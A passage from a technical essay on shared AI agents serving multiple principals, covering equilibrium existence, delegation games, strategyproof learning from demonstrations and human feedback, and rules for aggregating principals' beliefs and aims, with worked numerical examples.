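4. Once principal 1 plays safe, the second member does better by lying, so principal 2 plays safe too, and the cycle starts again.

Randomizing doesn't help, because even a tiny chance that principal 2 will choose A or B prevents principal 1 from acting fully on honest reports. A very small change in principal 2's choice probabilities therefore changes principal 1's options abruptly.

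Myerson relaxed the requirement on the principals. In his quasi-equilibrium, a principal may pass up a profitable change if a slight move by the other could make that change unworkable, so both principals playing safe qualifies. Roberson instead relaxes the condition on the members, who may gain up to a small amount ε on average from lying. He proves that under broad conditions an equilibrium then exists for every positive ε, with each principal doing as well as it can. In Myerson's example with ε equal to 0.1, principal 1 acts on the report 50 percent of the time and principal 2 does so 20 percent of the time. Their expected payoffs are 5.5 and 5.2, respectively.

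This doesn't remove the problem completely, because principal 2 stops acting on reports as ε shrinks to zero. At the limit, principal 1 would want to act on all of them, so the result is no longer an exact equilibrium. Roberson's other theorem restores exact equilibrium in a class of contests between one-member teams, under conditions that stop the principals' options from changing abruptly.

The executive and the legislature could get into a similar cycle if each gave orders on the advice of its own intelligence staff and each staff's honesty depended on the other principal's orders. A joint policy avoids the cycle among the principals because they choose it together. It also stays optimal over time, which separate contracts may not. *Principal-agent problem with multiple principals* (Hu, Ren and Yang, 2019) studies an agent who works for one principal at a time and can switch employers.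 With finitely many principals, the contract that looks best to a principal at the start may not be the one it would choose later, because the best terms depend on whether the agent is currently working for it.

### One agent for each principal

If the principals can't agree on sharing an agent, each may build its own. Estimating what they would get that way would help them judge the joint contract, because it is their alternative to an agreement. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study such arrangements in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, where each principal delegates its decisions to its own agent and the agents then interact.

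In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car's own objective favors the motorway whatever the other car does, so both take it and get stuck in traffic. The passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. If the first car took the beach road, which its passenger prefers, they would get 4 and 6. Giving the first car its passenger's preferences would be enough to produce this better outcome.

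That isn't always enough. Sourbut and colleagues show that agents can serve their own principals perfectly and still leave them with almost the worst possible total, because each agent's best move harms the other principal. They therefore measure control and cooperation separately:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | how much of what it could attain, given the others' choices, the agent does attain |
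| Cooperation | how similar the agents' preferences are to one another | how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close together |

Measures of the principals' control over their agents and of the agents' ability to cooperate give a provable limit on how far the principals' total welfare can fall short of its maximum. Even if the agents score perfectly on both, they are guaranteed only to reach a Pareto optimal outcome for the principals. To guarantee the highest total, they must also give the principals' utilities the right relative weights. Building separate agents therefore doesn't remove the problem of weighing one principal against another.

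Estimating the measures is harder than defining them. In tests on randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues could infer alignment from a sample of outcomes much more easily than capability, because observers rarely see what the agents could have achieved but didn't. Two governments comparing a joint system with rival ones would have the same problem, since they would have to estimate how well systems that don't yet exist would cooperate. The model also doesn't cover principals who share an agent or act themselves, and Sourbut and colleagues suggest both cases for future work.

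## Can the agent learn what principals want and believe if they may mislead it?

The priority-shifting theorem takes each principal's utilities and probabilities as given. A real agent would have to learn them from the principals, who know that what they reveal will affect its actions. Critch left for later research how a machine could learn utilities and beliefs, and how to give principals a reason to be honest about them. Multi-principal assistance games address the utilities. In these games, one agent infers several people's private reward functions from their actions.

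The simplest version is multi-principal apprenticeship learning, which Fickinger and colleagues introduced in July 2020 and developed in their second paper that December. Each of $N$ people shows the robot a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The robot infers their rewards and then chooses its own trajectory $\tau_R$ to maximize the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\tau_R).$$

Each person cares only about her own term, so she will give whichever demonstration leads the robot to the trajectory she likes best, even if she would have acted differently with no robot watching.

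### What Gibbard's theorems leave

A rule for turning people's demonstrations into a robot trajectory is "straightforward" if each person has a demonstration that is best for her whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved two theorems about such rules, and Fickinger and colleagues apply both to demonstrations. His 1973 theorem implies that a straightforward rule without chance either limits the robot to two possible trajectories or lets one person choose. His 1978 theorem implies that a straightforward rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two possible trajectories or let one person choose from a fixed menu, which may itself contain lotteries. One such rule is to pick a person at random and do what that person likes best.

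With three options, a voter can sometimes gain by not voting for her favorite. Suppose three people vote on which room a robot should clean, and the robot breaks ties at random. One voter values a clean kitchen at 0.5, a clean hall at 0.4 and a clean attic at 0.1. If the other two vote for the hall and the attic, voting for the kitchen produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while voting for the hall gets her 0.4. If the others vote for the kitchen and the attic, she should vote for the kitchen. Her best vote therefore depends on theirs. With only two rooms, she could never gain by voting for the one she likes less.

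Gibbard's theorems assume that people might have any preferences. Economists often avoid his conclusion by assuming that everyone has one ideal point and likes options less the farther they are from it, or by using payments. Fickinger and colleagues do neither, because rewards in real tasks can have several peaks and their model has no payments.

### Exaggerating to move the average

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behavior. A common method describes each trajectory by its features, such as the time spent in each room, and looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. If the robot pools everyone's demonstrations, its expected features $\phi$ will match their average:

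$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\tau_R)\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\tau_i).$$

A principal who knows what the others will demonstrate can solve this equation for her own trajectory. Suppose Alice wants the robot to spend six hours a day in the garden, and Bob demonstrates two. If Alice honestly demonstrates six, the robot will take the average and spend four. If she demonstrates ten, the average is six, which is what she wants.

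The trajectory that would give the liar the right average may be impossible, in which case she needs the closest possible one. Fickinger and colleagues show that finding it is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so computational difficulty won't prevent people from lying this way. The method finds a good lie but not always the best one, because it minimizes the distance to the features the liar wants. The July paper uses this distance as a stand-in for her actual reward, which is hard to optimize directly.

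The July paper tests the method on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 time steps. The second of two demonstrators gives the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first demonstrator cares only about the first feature, the second does best by demonstrating what she really wants. When the first cares only about the third feature, the solver finds a misleading trajectory that serves the second better. This confirms that her best demonstration depends on what the first demonstrator wants, though the test covers only one small grid and one misleading demonstrator.

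### Making a false demonstration expensive

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where racist posts would have had consequences for the people who wrote them.

Their remedy generalizes this idea. A mechanism is "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions while the robot is learning. Each person then chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximize

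$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\tau_R)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the importance of the demonstration's own consequences relative to what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $R_{\max}$, every rule is straightforward once $\beta > R_{\max}$. A misleading demonstration costs at least one point, which counts $\beta$ times, and the robot's conduct can't make up for more than $R_{\max}$. For other rewards, the condition is $\beta > R_{\max}/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and her next best. If rewards go up to 10 and the gap is 0.5, $\beta$ must exceed 20.

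(The December paper defines the cap as the largest reward for a single step. If the robot acts for many steps, the cap has to apply to its whole trajectory, because one false step in a demonstration could change everything the robot does afterward.)

In the December paper's grid experiment, the strategic demonstrator became honest when $\beta$ was above 100, and the total reward from the robot's conduct rose significantly. But a $\beta$ of 100 means that the demonstration matters to her a hundred times as much as what the robot does with it. According to the July paper, the weight on the learning phase grows with the number of demonstrations and shrinks with the number of times the robot acts. For a household robot that watches its owners for a week and then works for ten years, $\beta$ would be far below that level. The same is true of a military system, since governments can't fight a real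 war first to demonstrate how they want it to fight.

A smaller $\beta$ can still encourage honest voting. Suppose the robot cleans each of the three voters' chosen rooms once, then cleans the winning room once, so that $\beta$ is 1. The voter who faces a split between the hall and the attic now gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 from an honest vote and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from voting for the hall, so she votes honestly.

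The two papers give different figures for how much this helps in general. Both consider three voters and three options, with each voter's utilities adding up to one. The December paper finds that 1/3 of all possible sets of utilities are manipulable when $\beta$ is 0 and 1/9 when $\beta$ is 1. These figures imply that 2/9 are manipulable when people announce a vote but not when they demonstrate it, whereas the July paper gives that share as 1/9.

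The July and December papers also define manipulability differently. In the July paper, utilities are manipulable if some lie can beat every honest strategy. In the December paper, they are manipulable if the best strategy depends on what the others do. But for this vote, the two definitions cover the same cases. A vote matters only when the other two voters disagree. A voter then gains by lying in an announcement if their second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of 1/3 of all possible utilities. They gain by lying in a demonstration if twice the value of their second choice exceeds the value of their first plus 1/3, which is true of 1/9. The December figures are therefore right, and the 1/9 in the July paper seems to be a mistake.

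### Why knowing everyone's favorite is not enough

The July paper also studies people who take turns operating the robot. In this bandit version, each person knows what each of a fixed set of options is worth to her. The robot sees which option she chooses but not what she gets from it. It can hand the controls to someone or choose an option itself.

Suppose each person chooses an option on each of $T$ turns, and then the robot acts once. The robot counts the option each person chose most often as her vote and takes the option with the most votes. To cast a false vote, a person must spend at least half her turns on inferior options. If no option is worth more than $C$ to her and her favorite beats the next best by at least $\varepsilon$, she loses at least $T\varepsilon/2$ on those turns and can gain at most $C$ from the robot's action. Honesty is therefore her best strategy when $T > 2C/\varepsilon$.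 If $C$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, more than 20 turns each are enough.

Honest votes don't solve the whole problem, however. With one person who always chooses well, the robot can watch her, learn her favorite and choose it from then on, without any loss. With several people, it can keep losing the same amount at every step. In an example from the December paper, two people value three options as follows:

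| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Option 2 is best for the pair, but neither of them will choose it. They would behave the same way if option 2 were worth only 0.1 to each of them and their favorites 0.9, but then the robot should choose one of the favorites. The robot cannot learn which case it is in by watching them choose freely, however long it watches.

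To learn more, the robot has to make people reveal their second and third choices. Under the mechanism that Fickinger and colleagues propose, it carries out a person's choice only the first time she chooses that option. Because she prefers to get her rewards sooner, she works down her list from the top. An option earns one point when it is someone's first choice, half a point when it is her second, a third of a point when it is her third, and so on. Half the time, the robot stops early and picks an option completely at random. Otherwise, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points. In the example, this gives an expected total of about 0.66, which is better than the 0.6 from always choosing a favorite but well short of 0.8.

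The two researchers' papers measure the worst case by distortion, which is the best possible total divided by the total the robot can expect. For $M$ options, the mechanism's distortion is at most of order

$$\sqrt{M\log M}.$$

With 100 options, this expression is about 21, so ignoring a constant factor, the robot might achieve only a twentieth of what was possible. People have no reason to misreport their rankings because the scoring lottery amounts to drawing one person at random and then drawing an option from her ranking, which Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows.

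### Strategic feedback to language models

The same problem arises when companies train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the training favors the kind they prefer. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats these people as strategic once they understand how the developer will combine their judgments. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that most schemes that pay people to be truthful cover only one round of feedback, although people who give feedback repeatedly have more opportunities to manipulate it.

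*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets her way by claiming to care about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The paper also proves that any method that makes honesty the best strategy for all $k$ people achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof builds on Gibbard's result that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

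Their remedy estimates each person's reward function separately and, for each feature, uses the median weight instead of the average. If Alice wants six hours of gardening, Bob wants two, and a third person wants five, the median is five whether Alice asks for six or ten. She could still gain a little by exaggerating because the estimates contain errors, but this gain shrinks as each person makes more comparisons. With many people and many comparisons, the result also approaches the best average. These guarantees hold only if the model's behavior can vary independently in every feature, which rules out cases where more of one thing means less of another.

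*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable result for ordinary RLHF, which pools all the comparisons. Under the paper's assumptions, RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as answering each query the way a randomly drawn person would. If people's answers contain no random errors, nobody can gain by lying. The two results are compatible because Wojtowicz and colleagues treat every query as a choice between two answers, a case in which Gibbard's theorems allow honest voting, and add up the effects over all queries.

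This kind of voting ignores how strongly people feel. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few would suffer badly from it, the majority usually gets its way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting welfare loss, relative to the best outcome, can be arbitrarily large. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited.

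### Copying a rival's forecast

All these methods learn what people want while assuming that those people agree about how the world works. A shared agent whose principals disagree must also learn their beliefs, but the same behavior can reflect different beliefs. If the executive always wants the patrol force to inspect ships, it may think smuggling is common, or think it is rare but very harmful. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) gives a formal example in which different combinations of utilities and beliefs produce the same ranking of options. The distinction matters because a Pareto optimal agent adjusts each principal's priority according to how accurate their forecasts prove to be, regardless of their tastes.

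If the agent asks the principals what they want and believe, they can lie. The simplest lie is for one principal to report the other's world model as its own. Both reported models then make the same predictions, so the priority weights never change. But the agent will also use the copied model to judge what serves the copier's interests, even though the copier doesn't believe that model.

The two security firms illustrate this. As before, the first expects an alarm on 50 percent of nights and thinks 60 percent of alarms are genuine, while the second expects one on 10 percent of nights and thinks 5 percent are genuine. The first firm gains 10 from isolating a server if there is an intruder, and the second loses 5 if there isn't. Suppose the firms start with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and the first reports honestly.

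| What the second firm reports | Its weight after an alarm | First firm's gain × weight | Second firm's loss × weight | Does the agent isolate the server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its real beliefs | 0.32 | 4.1 | 1.5 | yes |
| The first firm's whole model | 0.70 | 1.8 | 1.4 | yes |
| The first firm's alarm frequency, with its own view of what alarms mean | 0.70 | 1.8 | 3.3 | no |

If the second firm copies the whole model, it keeps its weight of 0.70 but still doesn't get the decision it wants. It believes isolating the server will cost it 4.75 on average (0.95 × 5), but the agent now estimates the cost at 2 (0.4 × 5). The partial lie in the last row avoids this. Only predictions of what the agent observes affect the weights, so the firm can copy the forecast of alarms and keep its own opinion of what they mean. It loses only on quiet nights, when an honest report would have raised its weight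 from 0.70 to 0.81.

Critch warned that principals might also misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the agent's decisions affect them. The second firm could claim that isolating a server would probably bring down its whole network. If the agent believes this and never isolates one, it will never test the claim, so the firm will lose no weight for making it.

### When honesty pays and when it doesn't

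There is one sense in which the theorem rewards honest forecasts. After an observation $o$, the log odds between the two principals become

$$\ln\frac{w^1}{w^2} + \ln\mathbb{P}^1(o) - \ln\mathbb{P}^2(o).$$

The term $\ln\mathbb{P}^1(o)$ is the first principal's score under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts. If she reports anything other than her real probabilities, her expected score falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her belief and her report. Her report doesn't affect the other principal's score, so a principal who wanted only to raise her expected log odds would be honest. In the patrol example, an honest legislature expects the log odds to move 0.116 a day in its favor, and it would lose this entire expected gain if it copied the executive's forecast.

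But a principal has no particular reason to care about log odds. If the legislature wanted the highest expected weight after one day, it would do slightly better by reporting a 6 percent chance of a hostile signal instead of its real belief of 10 percent. Principals care about what the agent does, and this can give them a much stronger reason to lie.

Suppose Alice and Bob must report their beliefs about the cake to the robot, with starting weights of one half each. Alice is 90 percent sure of red, but she reports 50 percent, and Bob honestly reports that he is 90 percent sure of green. A red cake raises her weight to 0.83 (0.5 against 0.1), which is still enough to get her all of it. A green cake lowers it only to 0.36 (0.5 against 0.9), which is just enough for the robot to halve the cake. By her real beliefs she now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob can do the same to her:

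| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Alice gains by reporting 50 percent whatever Bob does, and Bob gains by reporting 50 percent whatever Alice does. If both do it, the robot always halves the cake, and each expects 7 points less than if both had been honest, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider might welcome this result, since the lies cancel a bet that rested on spurious unanimity.

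### Honest rules for preferences and beliefs together

Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, asked which decision rules are "strategyproof", meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting her values or beliefs. Each person reports how much she values every outcome and how likely she thinks every state of the world is. The rule then picks a plan that assigns an outcome to each state. An agent that observes the state and acts once would be carrying out such a plan.

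Bahel and Sprumont assume that if everyone has the same favorite plan, the rule picks it. They prove that in each state, a strategyproof rule must then choose some person's favorite outcome, though that person can differ between states. The rule can fix in advance whose favorite it chooses in each state, or it can let beliefs influence this division in two ways. One person may choose the group of states she thinks likeliest from a fixed menu and leave the rest to another. Or two people may each have a default group of states, which they swap if both prefer the other's.

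A swap rule could, by default, give the cake to Alice if it is green and to Bob if it is red. Since Alice thinks red is likelier and Bob thinks green is, they swap, and each expects 27, just as under the Pareto optimal policy. Neither has any reason to lie, because a false report could only prevent a swap they want or cause one they don't. The rule's weakness is that it never halves the cake. If both thought red was 60 percent likely, they wouldn't swap, and Alice would expect 12 and Bob 18, although an even split would give each of them 20.

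Bahel and Sprumont show that the only rules that are both strategyproof and ex ante Pareto optimal are dictatorships. So if the agent must learn everything from the principals' reports, and honesty must be best for each principal whatever the others report, the agent can choose a Pareto optimal policy only by serving a single principal.

The result applies when there are at least three possible outcomes and people might value them in any way. It therefore doesn't apply to the cake example, where everyone knows that Alice and Bob both want more cake. But in that example, the priority-shifting rule fails even the easier test of making honesty each person's best choice when the other is honest, because Alice gains by lying when Bob is honest.

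Disagreement about probabilities makes some compromise possible. Bahel and Sprumont note that Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that when everyone accepts the same objective odds, only lotteries over dictators are strategyproof and respect unanimity. People with different beliefs can also trade control of states, but only among states that offer the same options. If the patrol force can intercept a ship after a hostile signal but not on a quiet day, a strategyproof rule must settle in advance who decides on each kind of day, regardless of what the executive and the legislature expect.

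Even when honesty is the best strategy, people may not realize it. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which the worst that can happen to an honest person must be at least as good as the best that could happen if she lied. In Bahel and Sprumont's example, a city council lets a horse race decide where to build an airport. Ann picks the site if one horse wins, and Bob picks it if the other does. If Ann honestly names her favorite site, Bob might name the one she hates. If she lies and names her second favorite, Bob might name her favorite. Her answer has no effect on his, so she can't gain by lying, but someone who compares these two cases might think she could. Panda and Pramanik prove that among rules that respect unanimity, only a dictatorship meets the stricter standard.

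## How does the aggregation rule change who controls the agent?

An aggregation rule turns the principals' aims and beliefs into one course of action. The executive and the legislature could let the priority weights shift, or they could choose a different rule for their patrol force. To compare these rules, suppose the force watches for hostile signals for 30 days and takes one of three postures on the last evening.

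| Posture | Worth to the executive | Worth to the legislature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rear | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The executive still expects a signal on 30 percent of days and the legislature on 10 percent, and they start with equal weights. With shifting weights, the force goes forward if the executive's weight ends above 2/3, moves to the rear if it ends below 1/3, and takes the middle posture otherwise. Nine signals bring that weight to 0.99, so the force goes forward. Three bring it to 0.03, so the force moves to the rear. Six bring it to 0.64, which leads to the middle posture. No other number of signals does, because five give a weight of 0.31 and seven give 0.87.

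Both principals prefer this contract to a force that always takes the middle posture, which would give each of them 20. The executive thinks there is an 84 percent chance of seven or more signals and an 8 percent chance of exactly six, so it expects about 26.9. The legislature thinks there is a 93 percent chance of five or fewer, so it expects about 28.8. But their combined payoff is 40 only if exactly six signals appear, and 30 otherwise. The chance of exactly six is at most about 18 percent at any true frequency. If signals actually come on 20 percent of days, the executive will get 15.4 on average and the legislature 16.4.

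Here is what the force does under each rule:

| Rule | How the force chooses | 9 signals | 6 signals | 3 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting weights | Multiplies each principal's weight by the probability it gave to the signals | forward | middle | rear |
| Shifting weights with a cap | Never gives either principal a weight above 0.6 | middle | middle | middle |
| Fixed weights | Counts both principals equally and judges each one's payoff by its own forecast | middle | middle | middle |
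| Fixed weights, shared forecast | Counts both equally and judges both payoffs by one forecast that learns | middle | middle | middle |
| Worse-off principal first | Maximizes the lower of the two payoffs | middle | middle | middle |
| Unanimity with a default | Keeps the middle posture unless both principals want a change | middle | middle | middle |
| Ranked principals | Follows the executive, and the legislature only breaks ties | forward | forward | forward |

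The force learns nothing from the signals about how much either principal values a posture, so the signals can affect its choice of posture only if the rule uses them to change the weights.

With shifting weights, neither principal can change the posture alone after signing. Anyone can calculate the posture from the number of signals, but nobody knows that number in advance. If signals come on 20 percent of days, the force has a 39 percent chance of ending up forward and a 43 percent chance of ending up at the rear.

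Equal fixed weights also prevent either principal from changing the posture alone, but both know the posture before the patrol begins. The executive expects to give up 6.9 points for this certainty, and the legislature expects to give up 8.8.

### Applying a rule before or after the signals

The table applies each rule on day 30, when the force chooses its posture. The same rules can give the opposite result when applied to the principals' expectations before the patrol.

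One example is protecting the worse-off principal, which Fickinger and colleagues call the egalitarian criterion. On day 30, this criterion selects the middle posture, because either alternative leaves one principal with nothing. Before the patrol, the lower of the two principals' expectations is 20 if the force always takes the middle posture and 26.9 if the weights shift. Raising the executive's starting weight slightly, to 0.52, allows a contract under which each principal expects about 27.8. Applied before the patrol, the criterion therefore selects a contract that gives the legislature nothing after nine signals.

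Unanimity has the same weakness. On day 30, any move away from the middle posture hurts one principal, who will block it. But before the patrol, both would vote to replace the default with shifting weights. If the principals want either rule to protect whoever turns out to be wrong, the contract has to apply that rule on day 30 and prevent them from agreeing beforehand to replace it.

The egalitarian rule gives a principal some control through what it claims to want, even when the force applies the rule on the day. Suppose the legislature reports one third of its true values, 10 for the rear posture and 6.7 for the middle. The legislature now looks worse off, and the force can equalize the reported payoffs by choosing the rear with probability 4/7 and the middle otherwise. Measured by true values, the legislature gets 25.7 and the executive 8.6. The rule's outcome is only as predictable as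 the reports, and the rule requires the principals to agree on how to compare a point for one with a point for the other.

### What bargaining decides

The priority-shifting theorem leaves the starting weights open, and bargaining theory offers ways to choose them. The best-known method comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, which Critch and Russell cite. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each gain is measured from what that side would get without an agreement:

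$$\left(\mathbb{E}^1[U^1;\pi]-d^1\right)\left(\mathbb{E}^2[U^2;\pi]-d^2\right).$$

Here $d^1$ and $d^2$ are the principals' values if they reach no agreement. If both are zero, the solution is the contract produced by equal starting weights, with gains of 26.9 and 28.8.

Now suppose the executive could run a force of its own, worth 20 to it and nothing to the legislature. Nash's solution then gives the executive a starting weight of about 0.76. The shared force goes forward after six or more signals, takes the middle posture after five, and moves to the rear after four or fewer. The executive expects 28.6 and the legislature 26.8. Nash's formula gives more weight to the principal with the better alternative because that principal gains less from the agreement.

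The bargain sets the starting weights but does not affect how they change once the patrol begins. Whatever the starting weights, nine signals multiply the odds in the executive's favor by about 100, and three divide them by about 33. A stronger bargaining position therefore improves the executive's chances of getting the forward posture, but three signals still send the force to the rear.

If the two sides instead bargained on day 30, with nothing to fall back on, the middle posture would have the highest product, 20 × 20 = 400. Nash's solution therefore prevents the principals from betting on the signals only if they bargain after seeing the signals. Critch and Russell suggest extending bargaining theory to sequential decisions in future work.

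### Capping the weights

Capping the weights is a possible compromise that would let them respond to the signals while limiting each principal's control. A cap of 0.9 would not change the posture here, because nine signals would leave the executive with a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.99, which is still above the threshold of 2/3. A cap of 0.6 would keep the force in the middle posture, but the principals would lose everything they hoped to gain from betting.

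The right cap also depends on payoffs the principals may not know when they write the contract. If the middle posture turned out to be worth only 16 to each, the force would go forward whenever the executive's weight exceeded 0.53 (16/30), so a cap of 0.6 would no longer prevent it.

A cap can also make the order of the signals matter. Suppose the force keeps the executive's weight between 0.1 and 0.9, resetting it to the nearest limit whenever an update would take it outside that range. If nine signals come first and 21 quiet days follow, the executive ends with a weight of 0.1 and the force moves to the rear. If the quiet days come first, the executive ends with 0.9 and the force goes forward. Without the cap, the force would go forward in either case.

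The force can avoid this by keeping the full record and applying the cap only when it chooses a posture. Daily resetting helps a principal who has been losing, because a short run of good predictions is enough to recover. But it also makes the force's conduct harder to predict and heavily dependent on the last few days.

### Trusting a forecaster without serving its aims

The agent with two independent imaginary coins learned whose forecasts were better without giving that principal's aims extra weight. The patrol force can do the same by combining the two forecasts into one and updating only the combined forecast. If it starts by giving each principal's model a probability of one half, it estimates the chance of a signal the next day at 29.8 percent after nine signals, 22.7 percent after six and 10.6 percent after three.

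None of this affects the posture, but it can affect other decisions. Suppose the force can also warn merchant ships to stay in port the next day, and only the legislature cares about merchant shipping. A warning costs the legislature 2 in lost trade and saves it 8 if a signal follows, so it is worth issuing if the chance of a signal is above 25 percent. After nine signals, the force with the shared forecast issues the warning for the legislature's benefit, even though it relies almost entirely on the executive's model. It expects the warning to be worth about 0.4 to the legislature.

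With shifting weights, the force wouldn't issue the warning, because it judges the legislature's interests by the legislature's own forecast. At that forecast's 10 percent chance of a signal, a warning would leave the legislature 1.2 worse off on average. Because the forecast is mistaken, the force gives the legislature's interests less weight and also misjudges what would serve them. With fixed weights and separate forecasts, those interests would keep their weight, but the force would still misjudge what serves them.

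The shared forecast makes the posture fully predictable. It also makes the warnings predictable to anyone counting signals, because the force issues a warning after seven or more signals. Neither principal can stop the warnings alone. But if the legislature still believes that signals come on 10 percent of days, it will regard every warning as a mistake. The executive is indifferent, so in that case the force is acting against the only preference either principal has about warnings.

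### The price of separating beliefs from aims

Better weights would not remove this conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They proved that if such a procedure adopts any belief all members share and always makes Pareto optimal choices, its aggregation of beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's beliefs and ignores everyone else's.

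In the patrol example, using only one principal's forecast isn't enough to satisfy the Pareto condition. If the force uses the executive's forecast but counts both principals' payoffs equally, it still always takes the middle posture, and both principals would still rather bet. To keep this separation and also satisfy the Pareto condition here, the force would have to adopt both the forecast and the aims of the same principal.

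Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found the same difficulty using the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, a standard foundation for expected utility with personal probabilities. With weak versions of the Pareto principle, and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules remain. With a strong version, no rule does. The strong version requires a group to prefer an option if some member prefers it and nobody objects. A dictatorship fails this test because when the dictator is indifferent, as the executive is about merchant ships, it ignores everyone else. (The restrictions exclude some special relationships between the members' utilities or probabilities, and without them rules that aren't dictatorial may exist.)

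The executive and the legislature therefore have to give up either the separation or the Pareto principle. Shifting weights satisfy the Pareto principle, but they make the influence of a principal's aims depend on what it believed. With the shared forecast, the separation holds, but the agent sometimes overrides what both principals want. The no-betting criterion gives a reason to accept this when the principals agree only because their beliefs conflict.

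### Averaging forecasts

A shared forecast also requires a method of combining beliefs, and the choice of method affects how much control the principals keep. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. With equal weights, 30 percent and 10 percent give 20 percent. Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of its owner's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With equal weights, this means taking square roots:

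$$\frac{\sqrt{0.30\times 0.10}}{\sqrt{0.30\times 0.10}+\sqrt{0.70\times 0.90}} \approx 0.18.$$

The two methods give similar answers on the first day but respond very differently to evidence. The force that issued the warning used linear pooling once, at the start, and then updated the result by Bayes' rule. Suppose it instead averages the principals' current forecasts every day. The principals never change their minds, so the average stays at 20 percent after any number of signals. On the first day, the force would plan to warn merchant ships if nine signals appeared, but it would decide not to when they did.

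Geometric pooling avoids this inconsistency. The force gets about 18 percent whether it combines the forecasts before or after updating. But its forecast is still about 18 percent after nine signals, or after thirty. If the principals never revise their models, geometric pooling gives no extra weight to the one who has been predicting better.

According to Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, geometric pooling is the only way for a group to satisfy the following conditions while always maximizing expected utility:

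- **Dynamic rationality:** when everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- **Minimal Pareto:** when all members hold exactly the same beliefs and are indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
- **Continuity:** gradual changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

Dietrich proves that, for members with given utilities, the rules that meet these conditions are exactly those with

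$$U^0=\sum_j w^j U^j, \qquad \mathbb{P}^0(s)\;\propto\;\prod_j \mathbb{P}^j(s)^{v^j}, \qquad v^j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j v^j=1.$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world. The group combines its members' aims linearly and their beliefs geometrically. The theorem assumes that there is at least one state that every member considers possible, and it doesn't hold when there are exactly two states.

Dietrich illustrates the difference with a new version of the duel between two gentlemen, in which the second man may have a better weapon. Not fighting is worth 0. With linear pooling, the group values the duel at −0.75 and opposes it. Then everyone learns that neither man has a better weapon. Updating the group's original beliefs raises the value to 0.08, but averaging the two men's updated beliefs gives −0.19, so the group can't tell in advance whether it will favor the duel. With geometric pooling,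 the value is 0.01 whether the group pools beliefs before or after updating.

Linear pooling, which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler derived from their restricted Pareto condition, has its own advantage: its results don't depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose the 30 percent chance that the executive gives to a signal consists of 25 percent for a ship and 5 percent for an aircraft, and the legislature's 10 percent consists of 5 percent for each. Linear pooling gives a 20 percent chance of a signal whether the force combines the forecasts of a signal or combines the forecasts of ships and aircraft separately. Geometric pooling gives 17.9 percent in the first case and 16.9 percent in the second. Dietrich replies that people often revise their probabilities when they start thinking in finer categories, so the results of linear pooling may change in practice too.

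An agent that pools linearly only once is consistent because it never goes back to its principals. Dietrich's condition concerns a group whose opinion depends only on its members' current forecasts, which contain no record of who has predicted well. If the agent keeps asking for forecasts, principals can influence it by changing their minds or claiming to. When it asks only once, the signals determine which forecast it trusts, and principals can't pass on any better ideas they have later.

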